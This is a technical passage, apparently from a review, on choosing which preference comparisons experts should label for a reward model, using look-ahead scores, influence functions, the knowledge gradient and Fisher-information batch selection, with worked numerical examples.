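| Expected error reduction | 76.1 | 84.6 |
| Expected change in parameters | 78.3 | 84.6 |
| Expected model output change | 80.0 | 85.9 |

Expected error reduction did worse than random choice on ImageNet, which Freytag and colleagues attribute to wrong guesses about unknown labels. Output change depends less on these guesses because it only uses them to weight the candidate's two possible labels. Its results still improved considerably when the researchers gave it each candidate's true label instead. Scores that rely on guessed labels are therefore weakest in the first rounds, when p is estimated from very few labels.

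To count the wrong rankings that developers care about, we can replace S(q) with the probability that the model's favorite loses. Roy and McCallum tried this, did no better than random choice, and had no explanation. Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022) explained the result in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*. If neither answer to a candidate would flip a held-out prediction, the expected number of errors on that comparison stays the same. A's label would move the held-out probability from 0.679 to either 0.657 or 0.700, with equal chances. The average is still 0.679, so the expected error stays at 0.321 and A scores zero. Several such labels together might flip the ranking, but each scores zero on its own. Expected entropy does fall slightly, so A would get a small positive score if the score measured entropy instead. Mussmann and colleagues found that minimising entropy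 at each step led to fewer classification errors in the long run than minimising the errors themselves.

It is still useful to consider rankings, because a margin can be very uncertain and yet certainly positive, as Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. More labels would then narrow the margin's range without changing which output the model prefers. Output change counts that narrowing when it is measured on margins, but counts it less when measured on probabilities, because a probability near one can't change much.

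### What retraining would cost

Roy and McCallum could test the effect of possible labels before choosing a document because updating their classifier only meant changing some word counts. Each choice took under a second of computation, and they estimated that a person needs 30 seconds or more to label a document. Reward models take much longer to train. With 20,000 candidates, the pool size in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, and two possible labels each, one choice requires 40,000 retrainings. At three minutes each, they would take 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, on one machine.

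Roy and McCallum also suggested scoring only a random subset of the candidates, and used 250 in their experiments. That would reduce the work to 500 retrainings, or 25 hours, but the developer would never consider the other 19,750 candidates. Käding, Rodner and colleagues, in *Active and Continuous Exploration with Deep Neural Networks* (2016), applied output change to deep networks by replacing the full retraining with a single training step. Two methods from 2022 skip the training altogether.

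### Replacing retraining with a formula

Mohamadi and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input moves the prediction for another. It is the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

For a reward model, the natural prediction to use is the margin, so the kernel between two comparisons would be the inner product of their gradient differences. The kernel with the held-out comparison is −0.2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

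If a network's parameters move only a little in training, its predictions are almost linear in them, and one can calculate where training would end. Let X⁺ be the labelled inputs plus the candidate, and Y⁺ their labels plus the supposed one. The retrained prediction for any input x is then approximately

f⁺(x) ≈ f(x) + Θ(x, X⁺) Θ(X⁺, X⁺)⁻¹ (Y⁺ − f(X⁺)).

The last bracket is the amount by which the current predictions miss each label. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so that two near copies in the training data don't count double. Multiplying by Θ(x, X⁺) then gives the resulting change in the prediction at x. The kernel matrix for the already labeled examples is the same for every candidate, so the computer inverts it once and then updates the inverse with one extra row and column for each candidate.

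On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this was more than 100 times faster than retraining the network for each candidate, and the labels it chose produced a more accurate model. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the difficulty of training a network to convergence thousands of times, which makes the supposedly exact method noisy. They ran the same score with three other substitutes for retraining, including the single training step, and none beat random choice on MNIST.

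As a further shortcut, they scored only the model's most likely label for each candidate. For comparisons, this should have little effect on the relative scores. With one Newton step, the change from the likelier label and the expected change differ by a factor of 2p, where p is the probability of the likelier label. This factor is between 1 and 2, so the shortcut can change the ratio between two candidates' scores by at most a factor of two.

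On three harder image collections, the method matched or beat its best rival, but it remained slower than uncertainty sampling. It also relies on squared-error training, for which the formula has a closed form, while the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic. The method would suit work with experts particularly well because, after each answer, the developer can add one row and one column to the kernel and choose the next comparison without waiting for a retrained model. On MNIST, this one-at-a-time version clearly outperformed choosing in batches.

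### Replacing retraining with many models

Mussmann and colleagues keep many versions of the model and treat a hypothetical label as evidence about which versions are right. They create the versions with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They used 100 random patterns, each of which gives slightly different predictions.

For example, suppose two versions of the reward model have the same formatting weight but factual-support weights of 1.75 and −0.25, one standard deviation either side of 0.75. They assign B's first output probabilities of 0.971 and 0.378, and the better-supported held-out output probabilities of 0.852 and 0.438. Before B is labeled, the two versions count equally, so the held-out probability averages 0.645. If the expert picks B's first output, the first version counts for more and the average rises to 0.736. If the expert picks the second output, the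 average falls to 0.456. Labeling B would therefore reduce the expected entropy of the held-out prediction from 0.651 to 0.614 nats, which can be calculated without retraining. Both versions assign the same probabilities to C's outputs, so labeling C wouldn't change the held-out prediction.

Summed over the held-out set, this fall in entropy is the information that the candidate's label gives about the held-out labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues value labels in the same way. The expected entropy can't rise under this method, because the weighted probabilities always average to the original probability. It can rise when a single model is retrained instead. For example, on a held-out comparison where the outputs differ by three points of factual support and the margin is already 2.25, the Newton step for A raises the expected entropy from 0.315 to 0.318.

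Mussmann and colleagues ran two experiments on each of seven image collections, one with a shift between the initial labels and the data that mattered and one without. They counted a win only when the gap between two methods exceeded their combined standard deviations. Their entropy score beat random choice ten times and tied four times. It beat the rule that seeks information about the parameters four times and tied it ten times, with the widest gaps where the data had shifted. It tied BADGE, a method that picks batches of items with long and varied last-layer gradients, seven times and lost to it twice. BADGE failed to finish the other five experiments, in some cases after 14 days of computing. Without a shift, the entropy score's average accuracy was 0.1 to 4.4 points higher than random choice's, depending on the collection.

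### Look-ahead scores for reward models

All the experiments for both methods used image classifiers. Later researchers often treat expected error reduction as an ideal and approximate it with something that takes less compute. *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025), which studies models that imitate physics simulations, derives committee disagreement from expected error reduction by assuming that a new label mainly removes disagreement on or near the labeled item. This assumption ignores the label's effect on distant predictions, which look-ahead scores are meant to measure.

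Research on choosing preference labels has mostly used methods other than look-ahead scores. Zhao and Jun's review covers ten methods for language-model preferences and describes none of them as a look-ahead score; many rest on the statistical theory of experimental design. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) does use a look-ahead score, called Boundary Lookahead, with a reward model learned from preferences. It rates a trial by how well the trial should settle which outcomes the person prefers, after updates to the reward model and to a second model that predicts the trial's outcome. The score is used to optimise a process with a person in the loop, and it uses samples of possible reward weights much as Mussmann and colleagues use dropout.

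The 2,000 hours overstate the obstacle for a reward model with a linear last layer, because the Newton step needs only g, p and H, which the developer already has. None of these studies measured whether choosing outputs this way produces a better reward model than uncertainty sampling does.

### The value of a better choice

A developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several outputs could value a label by how much it improves the pick. The knowledge gradient, a score from the optimisation of expensive experiments, does this. If f(x) is the unknown value of option x, the score for a comparison is

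p · max E[f(x) | first wins] + (1 − p) · max E[f(x) | second wins] − max E[f(x)],

where E is the expected value and each maximum runs over the available options.

Suppose the developer must choose between the two held-out outputs, and set the value of the worse-supported one at zero. The other is currently worth 0.75, so the developer would pick it. B's label would raise that value to 0.98 with probability 0.818. Otherwise the value would fall to −0.27, and the developer would switch to the alternative and get zero. The expected value of the choice with B's label is therefore 0.818 × 0.98 = 0.80, so the label is worth 0.05. A's label is worth nothing here because the same output would stay ahead whichever way the expert answered. C's label is also worth nothing. When only a few options are at stake, the knowledge gradient has the same weakness as counting wrong rankings, since it assigns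 no value to labels that can't change the choice on their own.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for the expected values after a comparison, which earlier researchers had only approximated. Their model is a Gaussian process, with a normal distribution function in place of the logistic one. Learning that x₁ beat x₂ then amounts to learning that a normally distributed quantity, the difference in value plus noise, is positive. The expected value of any option x rises from its current mean by

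[φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] · Cov[f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)] / √(Var[f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + 1),

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal, and τ is the expected difference in value divided by the same square root. The ratio φ(τ)/Φ(τ) grows as the result becomes more surprising. The covariance passes the news on to related options and makes the change negative for options that resemble the loser.

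Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six standard mathematical functions with two to seven inputs. The task was to find each function's highest point using 100 noisy comparisons after a small initial set. When comparisons among the best 1% of points were wrong 10% of the time, the knowledge gradient outperformed every rival on all but one function. It remained competitive when they were wrong 30% of the time. In a separate test without noise, a simpler rule called EUBO, which chooses the pair whose better member has the highest expected value, did slightly better, missing the top by 0.0182 against 0.0191. The knowledge gradient was still calculated as if there were noise, so it avoided comparing points that were close together.

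These tests involve one function and one best point. A reward model has to identify good outputs for many prompts, so the developer would have to average the gain over prompts. In reinforcement learning, other researchers value labels by their effect on the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) defines the best set of reward labels as the one that produces the policy with the highest return after training. It also uses the labels to train a reward model. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies a version of the problem without a learned reward model, so the labels matter only through their effect on the policy.

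### Learning to predict what a label is worth

One can estimate a label's value from experience instead of computing it from the model's own predictions. *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos, 2015) treats the expected reduction in loss as a statistical quantity to estimate. *Learning Active Learning from Data* (Konyushkova, Sznitman and Fua, 2017) trains a separate model to predict this reduction.

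One method starts with a dataset whose labels are all known. Researchers train a classifier on a few of the labeled items, add one more, retrain, and record how much the error on test data fell. With each result they store features such as the classifier's predicted probability for the added item, the number of labels so far, and how much the classifier's internal votes vary. After many repetitions, they train a regression model to predict the fall in error from these features. On a new problem, the developer requests a label for the item with the largest predicted fall. The retraining used to measure each label's effect all happens in advance, and the regression model is trained on measured errors rather than the classifier's own estimates of its error.

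Konyushkova and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows what such a predictor could learn. They drew points from two overlapping clouds and averaged the results of 10,000 runs. When the clouds were the same size, the most useful points to label were those with predicted probabilities nearest one half, as uncertainty sampling assumes, but when one cloud was twice the size of the other, the most useful probability moved away from one half. They report that predictors trained on simple artificial data like this also worked well on real problems, including biomedical images and particle physics.

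*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) trains a predictor of how well a reward model will perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels, and uses it to decide which comparisons people should label. The predictor captures the advantage of a human label over an AI label for the same comparison, which can be small even when the comparison is well worth labelling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide when to consult an expensive language-model judge, without predicting how much the judgement would help.

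## Can influence functions rank an output before its label is known?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining it. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points a fitted model depends on most. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning, using examples that were already labeled. A developer choosing comparisons for an expert to label doesn't have the labels yet, and averaging the influence over the possible labels, weighted by the reward model's predicted probabilities, gives zero for every candidate.

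The developer can still use influence to rank unlabelled comparisons, but has to change the score first. They can ignore the direction of the effect, guess the label, add a second-order term, or take the label probabilities from a source other than the reward model.

### The effect of one example

Suppose the developer adds one example with loss ℓ to the training data. The example pushes the parameters in the direction −∇ℓ, which lowers its own loss. Moving the parameters raises the loss on the old data, and H measures how steeply. The parameters settle where the two effects balance:

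change in parameters ≈ −H⁻¹∇ℓ.

Koh and Liang define H as an average over the n training examples and give a new example a weight of 1/n, which produces the same result.

The developer usually cares about some quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the margin of a held-out comparison or the loss on a validation set (labelled comparisons kept out of training). If v is the gradient of that quantity, then

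change in the quantity ≈ −vᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

For a comparison, ∇ℓ is −(1 − p)g if the first output wins and pg if the second wins. The estimated change is therefore

(1 − p) · vᵀH⁻¹g if the first output wins, and −p · vᵀH⁻¹g if the second wins.

The vector H⁻¹v is the same for every candidate, so the developer computes it only once. For each candidate, the developer then computes g and one inner product instead of retraining the model twice.

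### Why the average influence is zero

Weighting the two changes by the model's own probabilities gives

p(1 − p) · vᵀH⁻¹g − (1 − p)p · vᵀH⁻¹g = 0.

The two labels' terms cancel for every candidate and every v because they have opposite signs, whereas in expected gradient length they were equal and added up. A forecaster who expects to raise tomorrow's forecast should raise today's. Similarly, if a reward model's own probabilities implied that B's label would raise the factual-support weight on average, the weight would already be too low according to those probabilities.

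Xu and Kazantsev (2019), in *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions*, proved the result for any classifier trained with the logarithmic loss. In their version, the average is the same constant for every candidate, so it still can't be used to rank them. The constant can differ from zero because they include a share of the regularisation penalty in each example's loss. Eaton (2024), in *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning*, found the same problem in models that predict numbers.

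The look-ahead scores avoided this problem because entropy is a curved function of the margin. Labelling B lowered the expected entropy of the held-out prediction by 0.023 nats, but a first-order estimate gives no change. At the held-out margin of 0.75, entropy falls by about 0.163 nats per unit of margin, so to first order the expected label lowers entropy by 0.060 nats and the surprising label raises it by 0.267. These changes cancel when weighted by the label probabilities, 0.818 and 0.182. In the refit, the surprising label raises entropy by only 0.057 nats because the entropy curve flattens near its peak.

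Adding a second-order term accounts for most of the difference. The term is half the curvature of the entropy times the expected squared change in the margin. Using the margin changes from the refit, it is ½ × (−0.159) × 0.234 = −0.019 nats.

Even with full retraining, the effect that remains after the cancellation can be small. Xu and Kazantsev retrained a classifier with each possible label and averaged the results, weighting each by the model's own probability for that label. The averages fell in such a narrow range that Xu and Kazantsev thought small numerical errors in training could change the ranking.

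The cancellation also disappears if the label probabilities come from another source. Let π be an outside estimate of the probability that the expert prefers the first output. The average influence is then

(π − p) · vᵀH⁻¹g.

A candidate now scores high if the outside source disagrees with the reward model and the disagreement matters for v. Suppose a second model estimates that nine in ten experts would choose C's plainly formatted output, so π = 0.1 while p = 0.881. C's label would lower the formatting weight by 0.156 on average, from 0.25 to about 0.09. The score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the outside source, and a developer with an excellent source would need the expert less.

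Treating both labels as equally likely sets π to one half. Xu and Kazantsev suggest a middle option, softening the model's probabilities by dividing the margin by a number called the temperature. A high temperature would suit the early rounds, when the model has seen little data, and the developer could lower it later. They left this for future work.

### Ignoring the direction

The simplest fix is to average the size of the change and ignore its sign:

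p(1 − p) · |vᵀH⁻¹g| + (1 − p)p · |vᵀH⁻¹g| = 2p(1 − p) · |vᵀH⁻¹g|.

This is the expected absolute influence. It is the formula for the expected change in a held-out margin after one Newton step, with H replacing H′ and any target gradient v replacing h. The table gives the scores for two target margins. The first is from the earlier held-out comparison, whose outputs differ by one point of factual support. The second is from a comparison whose outputs differ by one point of formatting.

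| Candidate | 2p(1 − p) | Influence on factual support, v = (0, 1) | Influence on formatting, v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.0075 |
| B | 0.298 | 0.597 | 0 |
| C | 0.210 | 0 | 0.042 |

The rule picks B for the first target and C for the second. C's best score is still less than half of A's score on factual support, because the 40 in H keeps the formatting weight almost fixed. If the held-out outputs differed by one point in both features, so that v = (1, 1), the scores would be 0.093 for A, 0.597 for B and 0.042 for C.

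Eaton squares the influence instead, which for a comparison gives an average of p(1 − p)(vᵀH⁻¹g)². With several target examples, the developer can either square the influence on each target and add the squares, or add the influences and square the total. The first method requires a separate H⁻¹v for every target. The second needs only one such vector, but an increase in loss on one target cancels an equal decrease on another. Eaton concedes that neither method is easy to justify, since the aim is to reduce the loss and both scores can also be high for labels that increase it.

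Eaton also proposes a score that needs no target examples. It uses the influence on the regularisation penalty, which is typically the squared length of the weight vector, so v is proportional to the weights. With v = (0.25, 0.75), the expected absolute influence is 0.073 for A, 0.447 for B and 0.011 for C. He argues that an example is informative if its prediction shifts a lot when the model fits the data slightly more or less closely. A drawback is that if the trained factual-support weight were zero, that entry of v would be zero too, and B would score zero even though the data had left the weight very uncertain.

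### Why influence overstates B

The expected absolute influence of B is 0.597, but refitting with one Newton step moved the same margin by only 0.37 on average. With the surprising label, the margin falls from 0.75 to −0.89 according to the influence estimate, but only to −0.27 in the refit.

The difference comes from B's own curvature. In deriving the formula, Koh and Liang keep only the terms proportional to the weight on the new example, and this drops the example's contribution to H. The refit uses H′, which includes it. For B, that means dividing by 1.597 instead of 1, and 0.597 / 1.597 = 0.37. In general, influence overstates the one-step refit by a factor of

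1 + p(1 − p) · gᵀH⁻¹g,

which is 1.01 for A, 1.60 for B and 1.17 for C. The factor doesn't depend on v. It is largest for candidates with big differences in directions that past labels haven't settled, so leaving it out can change the ranking as well as the scale. With a linear last layer, the developer can simply divide by it.

The Newton step is also an approximation, but a more accurate one here. If we keep the quadratic approximation for the old data but use B's exact loss, the average change is 0.36.

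Koh and Liang could ignore this term because their main test removed single examples from a training set of 55,000, where one example adds almost nothing to H. An expert project may have a few hundred labels, and some directions may have had the equivalent of only four, so one more label could change H considerably in those directions.

### Methods that fill in the missing label

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Selection for Active Learning*, assume that the model's most likely label for each image is correct. They use that label to compute the image's influence on the loss over a labelled reference set, and choose the images that should reduce the loss most.

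In one test, Liu, Ding and colleagues compared using the gradient for the single most likely class with averaging the gradients for the two, five or ten most likely classes, weighted by the model's probabilities. The learner classified small images from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, starting with 1,000 labelled images and adding 1,000 per round. At 9,000 images, accuracy was 89.26% with the single best guess, 83.03% with all ten classes and 86.50% with random choice. They explain that the gradients for the first and second guesses sometimes point in opposite directions and cancel. An average over all ten classes covers every possible label, so the gradients should cancel completely, and numerical error presumably decided the ranking. A comparison has only two possible labels, so the gradients cancel completely as soon as the average includes the second.

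The method's advantage would be smaller in practice than in the classification experiments, which used the test set as the reference set and so let the rule choose images with the help of the test labels. With the labelled training images as the reference set, the method's accuracy at 9,000 images was 88.71%, compared with 88.61% for a rule that only spreads the labels over the feature space. The method also had almost no lead over random choice at 3,000 images, with 67.72% compared with 67.55%.

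Guessing the label has the advantage of keeping the sign of the influence, but it can rank outputs badly when the model is mistaken. Suppose the reference set contains a comparison with equal formatting in which the expert preferred the less well-supported output. The reward model predicts that B's better-supported output will win. That label would raise the factual-support weight and increase the error on the reference comparison, so B gets the lowest score of the three. If experts in this field do prefer less well-supported outputs, B's true label would do more than A's or C's to correct the mistake. The expected absolute influence ranks B first in either case.

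Xu and Kazantsev compared several ways to handle the missing label, including assuming the most favorable label, assuming the least favorable one, and averaging over the possible labels. They also ran an ideal version that used each candidate's true label. One artificial dataset started with ten labels that misled the classifier. Uncertainty sampling needed 230 labels to reach an accuracy of 0.966, and 170 of them were in the two misleading clusters. An influence rule that averaged over the possible labels avoided this problem and needed far fewer labels, even counting the 53 in the development set that it used as its target. When the rule assumed the least favorable label instead, it started with two clusters of distracting points far from the decision boundary.

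On two real datasets, of letter images and film-review sentences, the ideal version did well when its goal was to reduce the loss on the development set. None of the practical versions consistently beat the baselines, which included random choice and uncertainty sampling. When the goal was to lower the entropy of predictions on unlabelled data, the ideal version achieved it but learned more slowly than any other rule. This conflicts with the good results that Mussmann and colleagues got with an entropy score on images. Their method updated the weights on many versions of a model, while Xu and Kazantsev used first-order influence on one, so the slow learning may be due to the estimate as well as the goal.

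*Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation* (2024) assigns labels without an annotator. This avoids waiting for an expert's label but loses the expert's judgement, which a reward model is supposed to learn. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses mathematics problems for reinforcement learning by their influence, using the model's stored attempts at each one. A program can check whether those attempts reached the right answer, but it can't supply an expert's preference between two essays.

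### Checking labels that people have already given

Most work on influence and human preferences concerns comparisons that people have already judged. When the label is known, the signed influence doesn't cancel, and researchers use it to find the labels that make a model worse. This can show which past judgements an expert should check, but it doesn't help a developer choose the next comparison.

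Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels in a spam email dataset, then used influence functions to rank the emails by how strongly training on each one affected the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking them at random or in order of training loss.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did something similar with a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset to favor longer answers. Their validation set contained comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. Ranking the labels by their influence on the validation loss separated flipped from unflipped labels with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for measures of uncertainty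 or distance. When the labels were flipped to favor flattering answers instead, the influence ranking had an area of 0.711.

They then looked for errors in the original labels. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 labels with the most harmful estimated influence to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Of the other 53 flagged labels, 38 were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting every flagged label would also remove many good ones.

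The choice of v matters here as much as it did in the example. Fifty validation comparisons were enough to detect the length bias, but when the validation set came from a different dataset, the area fell from 0.80 to 0.62. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got better results by changing only how v was built. It selected instruction-tuning examples, all with known responses, and gave more weight to target examples the model already leaned toward. On Llama-2-13B, training on its top 5% of the data beat training on a random 5% by nine points on a multilingual question-answering test, but by less than two points on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

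Finding bad labels doesn't guarantee that removing them will improve the reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons between summaries, and estimated each one's influence on 100 validation comparisons. Removing the most harmful 10% and retraining raised test accuracy by at most 1.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain over training on everything. With 1,000 test comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for a single model's accuracy extends about 3 points either way. To save computation, they had also deleted the posts being summarized, so the model judged each summary without its source.

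They also tested gradient similarity, which leaves out H⁻¹ and uses vᵀ∇ℓ alone. It was no better than random choice at finding harmful comparisons, but it was better than influence at finding helpful ones. When they removed the 30% of comparisons with the most helpful gradient similarity scores, the retrained model's accuracy fell to chance. When they used influence scores instead, accuracy was roughly 56%. Liu, Ding and colleagues also lost little by leaving out H⁻¹, as their accuracy fell only from 89.26% to 88.60%.

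Leaving out H⁻¹ would matter a great deal in the two-feature example. For v = (1, 1), it raises C's score from 0.042 to 1.68 and puts C ahead of B. The result may differ from that of Liu, Ding and colleagues because they started from a random sample, whereas the earlier labels in the example were very lopsided.

Higher influence isn't always better, even when the label is known. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 5,000 labelled comparisons into three equal groups by their influence on a validation set, then continued DPO training on each group separately. Training on the lowest-influence group raised the loss on test comparisons, and training on the middle group lowered it steadily. Training on the highest-influence group lowered the loss at first and then raised it, which they attribute to overfitting.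 They used gradient similarity in place of the full influence formula, so comparisons may have ranked in the top group partly because they had large gradients in directions that training had already settled.

To fix this, they kept only comparisons in the middle of the range. Because the gradients took about ten hours to compute for a 1-billion-parameter model, they replaced influence with two measures that took about five minutes. One is the implicit reward margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and the other is the fall in a comparison's loss when the model trains on the validation set. Models trained on the 50% to 64% of comparisons that passed both filters outperformed models trained on all of them. Different comparisons passed for different models, so a developer can't reuse one model's list for another. Both measures require knowing which answer was preferred, so neither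 can be used directly on unlabelled pairs.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

Influence estimates can be very accurate for small models. Koh and Liang removed individual images of handwritten digits from the training data of a logistic regression model, retrained it, and found that the actual changes in test loss closely followed the estimates. When they repeated this with a neural network of 2,616 parameters that hadn't finished training, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was still 0.86.

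Later tests on deeper networks were less encouraging. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget data, summarises an extensive study by Basu and others, who found that influence estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. Their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation. Other researchers have since defended the estimates, partly by arguing that retraining is the wrong comparison. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, takes this view and treats influence in neural networks as a measure of how the trained model responds when an example gets more weight, not as a forecast of retraining without it. This describes reasonably well what happens when a developer continues training the current reward model on new labels, but it is a worse description of starting again from the original language model.

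Hardly anyone can check influence estimates for large language models against exact influence. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the exact comparison requires retraining the model once per training example, which is infeasible at that scale, and that the results are highly sensitive to randomness in retraining. For the same reason, Min and colleagues never compared their estimates with exact influence. They relied on the method's success at finding biased labels, which shows that the ranking is informative but not that the predicted changes are the right size.

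A reward model with fixed features and a linear last layer is a much easier case, and Xu and Kazantsev tested something close to it. They turned film-review sentences into features with BERT, a pretrained language model, and fitted a logistic regression to 50 labels. For each of 500 candidates, they compared the estimated effect of adding it to the training data with the actual effect after retraining. The estimates worked well for single candidates, however they handled the missing label. For batches of ten, the estimates still correlated strongly with the actual effects but were consistently too large.

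The omitted curvature would explain this. First-order influence adds up the effects of the labels in a batch without accounting for the curvature each label adds. For ten copies of B, all won by the better-supported output, it predicts that the factual-support weight will rise by 3.65. One Newton step that includes their curvature raises it by 0.52. Removing a group of examples shrinks H, so first-order influence should then underestimate the effect. Xu and Kazantsev mention a concurrent study of group effects that did find underestimates. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order term for groups and got estimates for linear models that correlated better with the results of retraining.

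## How do Fisher information scores account for labels already collected?

Fisher information scores measure how much a comparison would add to the information matrix H, relative to what H already contains. Expected gradient length ignores H, while influence estimates use it but treat each candidate as if it were the only one. A developer who sends experts ten comparisons at a time also has to consider what each one adds to the other nine. The developer can do this by updating H as each comparison is chosen, before the experts answer, because a comparison's contribution, p(1 − p)ggᵀ, doesn't depend on the answer.

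### Near-duplicates in a batch

Suppose the pool contains ten near copies of each of the three candidates. The copies of B might be ten prompts, each with two equally well-formatted answers that differ by two points in factual support. A rule that scores candidates one at a time, such as expected gradient length, gives all ten copies of a candidate almost the same score. Expected gradient length would therefore fill a batch of ten with copies of C.

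Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) had this problem in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, where they learned how people want robots to move. Small changes to a question barely changed its score, so the top-scoring questions were nearly identical. They also couldn't check every possible batch, because there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200.

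### The D-optimal gain

D-optimal design chooses the labels that maximise the determinant of H. For a diagonal matrix, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, so in the example it is 40 × 1 = 40. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. If the developer adds one comparison, a standard identity gives

det(H + p(1 − p)ggᵀ) = det(H) · [1 + p(1 − p) · gᵀH⁻¹g].

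Taking logarithms and subtracting log det(H) gives the D-optimal gain:

gain = log(1 + p(1 − p) · gᵀH⁻¹g).

The term gᵀH⁻¹g is approximately the variance of the candidate's margin, given the labels so far. The variance is large if the labeled data contain few similar outputs, and small if experts have split evenly over many similar pairs. Uncertainty sampling ranks these two cases equally.

| Candidate | p(1 − p) | Variance of the margin, gᵀH⁻¹g | Product | D-optimal gain |
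|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.149 | 4.0 | 0.597 | 0.468 |
| C | 0.105 | 1.6 | 0.168 | 0.155 |

The rule picks B, whereas uncertainty sampling picked A and expected gradient length picked C. C has the longest gradient, but it would raise the formatting entry of H by only 17%, from 40 to 46.7, while B would raise the factual-support entry by 60%.

The gain also avoids the problem that units caused for expected gradient length. If the developer records factual support in tenths of a point, B's g becomes ten times as long and the matching entry of H becomes 100 times as large, so gᵀH⁻¹g is still 4. The gain stays exactly the same only if the developer also rescales the regularisation.

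### Scoring a batch

To choose a batch, the developer picks the highest-scoring candidate, adds its contribution to H, rescores the rest and repeats. Adding one copy of B makes H diag(40, 1.597). The next copy scores lower because factual support is now less uncertain.

| Copies of B already in the batch | Gain from another copy of B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.468 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.155 |
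| 2 | 0.241 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.155 |

Labels on B provide no information about formatting, so C's gain doesn't change. The sixth choice is therefore C, and the full batch of ten contains seven copies of B and three of C. Its total gain is 2.05, compared with 1.94 for ten copies of B. Scoring each of those ten copies separately and adding the scores would have given 4.68. The mixed batch is only slightly better because the earlier labels left factual support so uncertain that even a seventh copy of B is worth choosing.

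Choosing one candidate at a time doesn't always find the best batch, but it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible batch's gain. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) explains that this guarantee follows from submodularity, the property that a candidate's gain never increases as the batch grows.

The calculation keeps p and g fixed until the experts answer. If the developer then retrains the whole network, the features change and the old H no longer matches the model. The developer has to recompute every past label's contribution to H with the new features.

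### Choosing labels for a target

Like the parameter-information rule that Bickford Smith and colleagues tested, the D-optimal gain rewards a proportional reduction in uncertainty in any direction, whether or not that direction matters for the outputs the reward model will score. Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Gone Fishing*, proposed a method called BAIT that takes this into account. For each target comparison, let h be the gradient difference and q the predicted probability. The target's information matrix is

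F = Σ q(1 − q)hhᵀ,

and BAIT chooses the batch that minimises

tr(F · H_new⁻¹) = Σ q(1 − q) · hᵀH_new⁻¹h,

where H_new includes the batch and tr is the trace. This is the total variance of the target margins, with more weight on the less confident predictions. Ash and colleagues use the whole unlabelled pool as the target, but a developer could use any set of comparisons.

For linear regression with normally distributed noise and a normal prior on the weights, Ash and colleagues show that the objective equals the expected squared error on the target, up to a constant. In that case, the whole set can be chosen before any labels are collected. A reward model still benefits from several rounds of labeling, because p(1 − p) depends on the weights.

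The Sherman-Morrison identity gives the gain from one candidate. With c = p(1 − p),

(H + cggᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − c · H⁻¹ggᵀH⁻¹ / (1 + c · gᵀH⁻¹g).

Multiplying by F and taking the trace shows how much the objective falls:

BAIT gain = p(1 − p) · gᵀH⁻¹FH⁻¹g / [1 + p(1 − p) · gᵀH⁻¹g].

Writing out F turns the numerator into

Σ q(1 − q) · p(1 − p) · (hᵀH⁻¹g)².

Each term in the sum is the candidate's squared influence on the loss of one target comparison, averaged over both comparisons' labels. Apart from the sign, the influence is the product of the two comparisons' loss gradients with H⁻¹ between them. The denominator is the factor by which first-order influence overstated the effect of a one-step refit.

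This also answers Eaton's concern that squared influence counts harmful changes as well as helpful ones. Apart from the denominator, squared influence measures how much the label would reduce the variance of the target margins. That reduction is useful whichever way the expert answers, at least if the model's assumptions hold.

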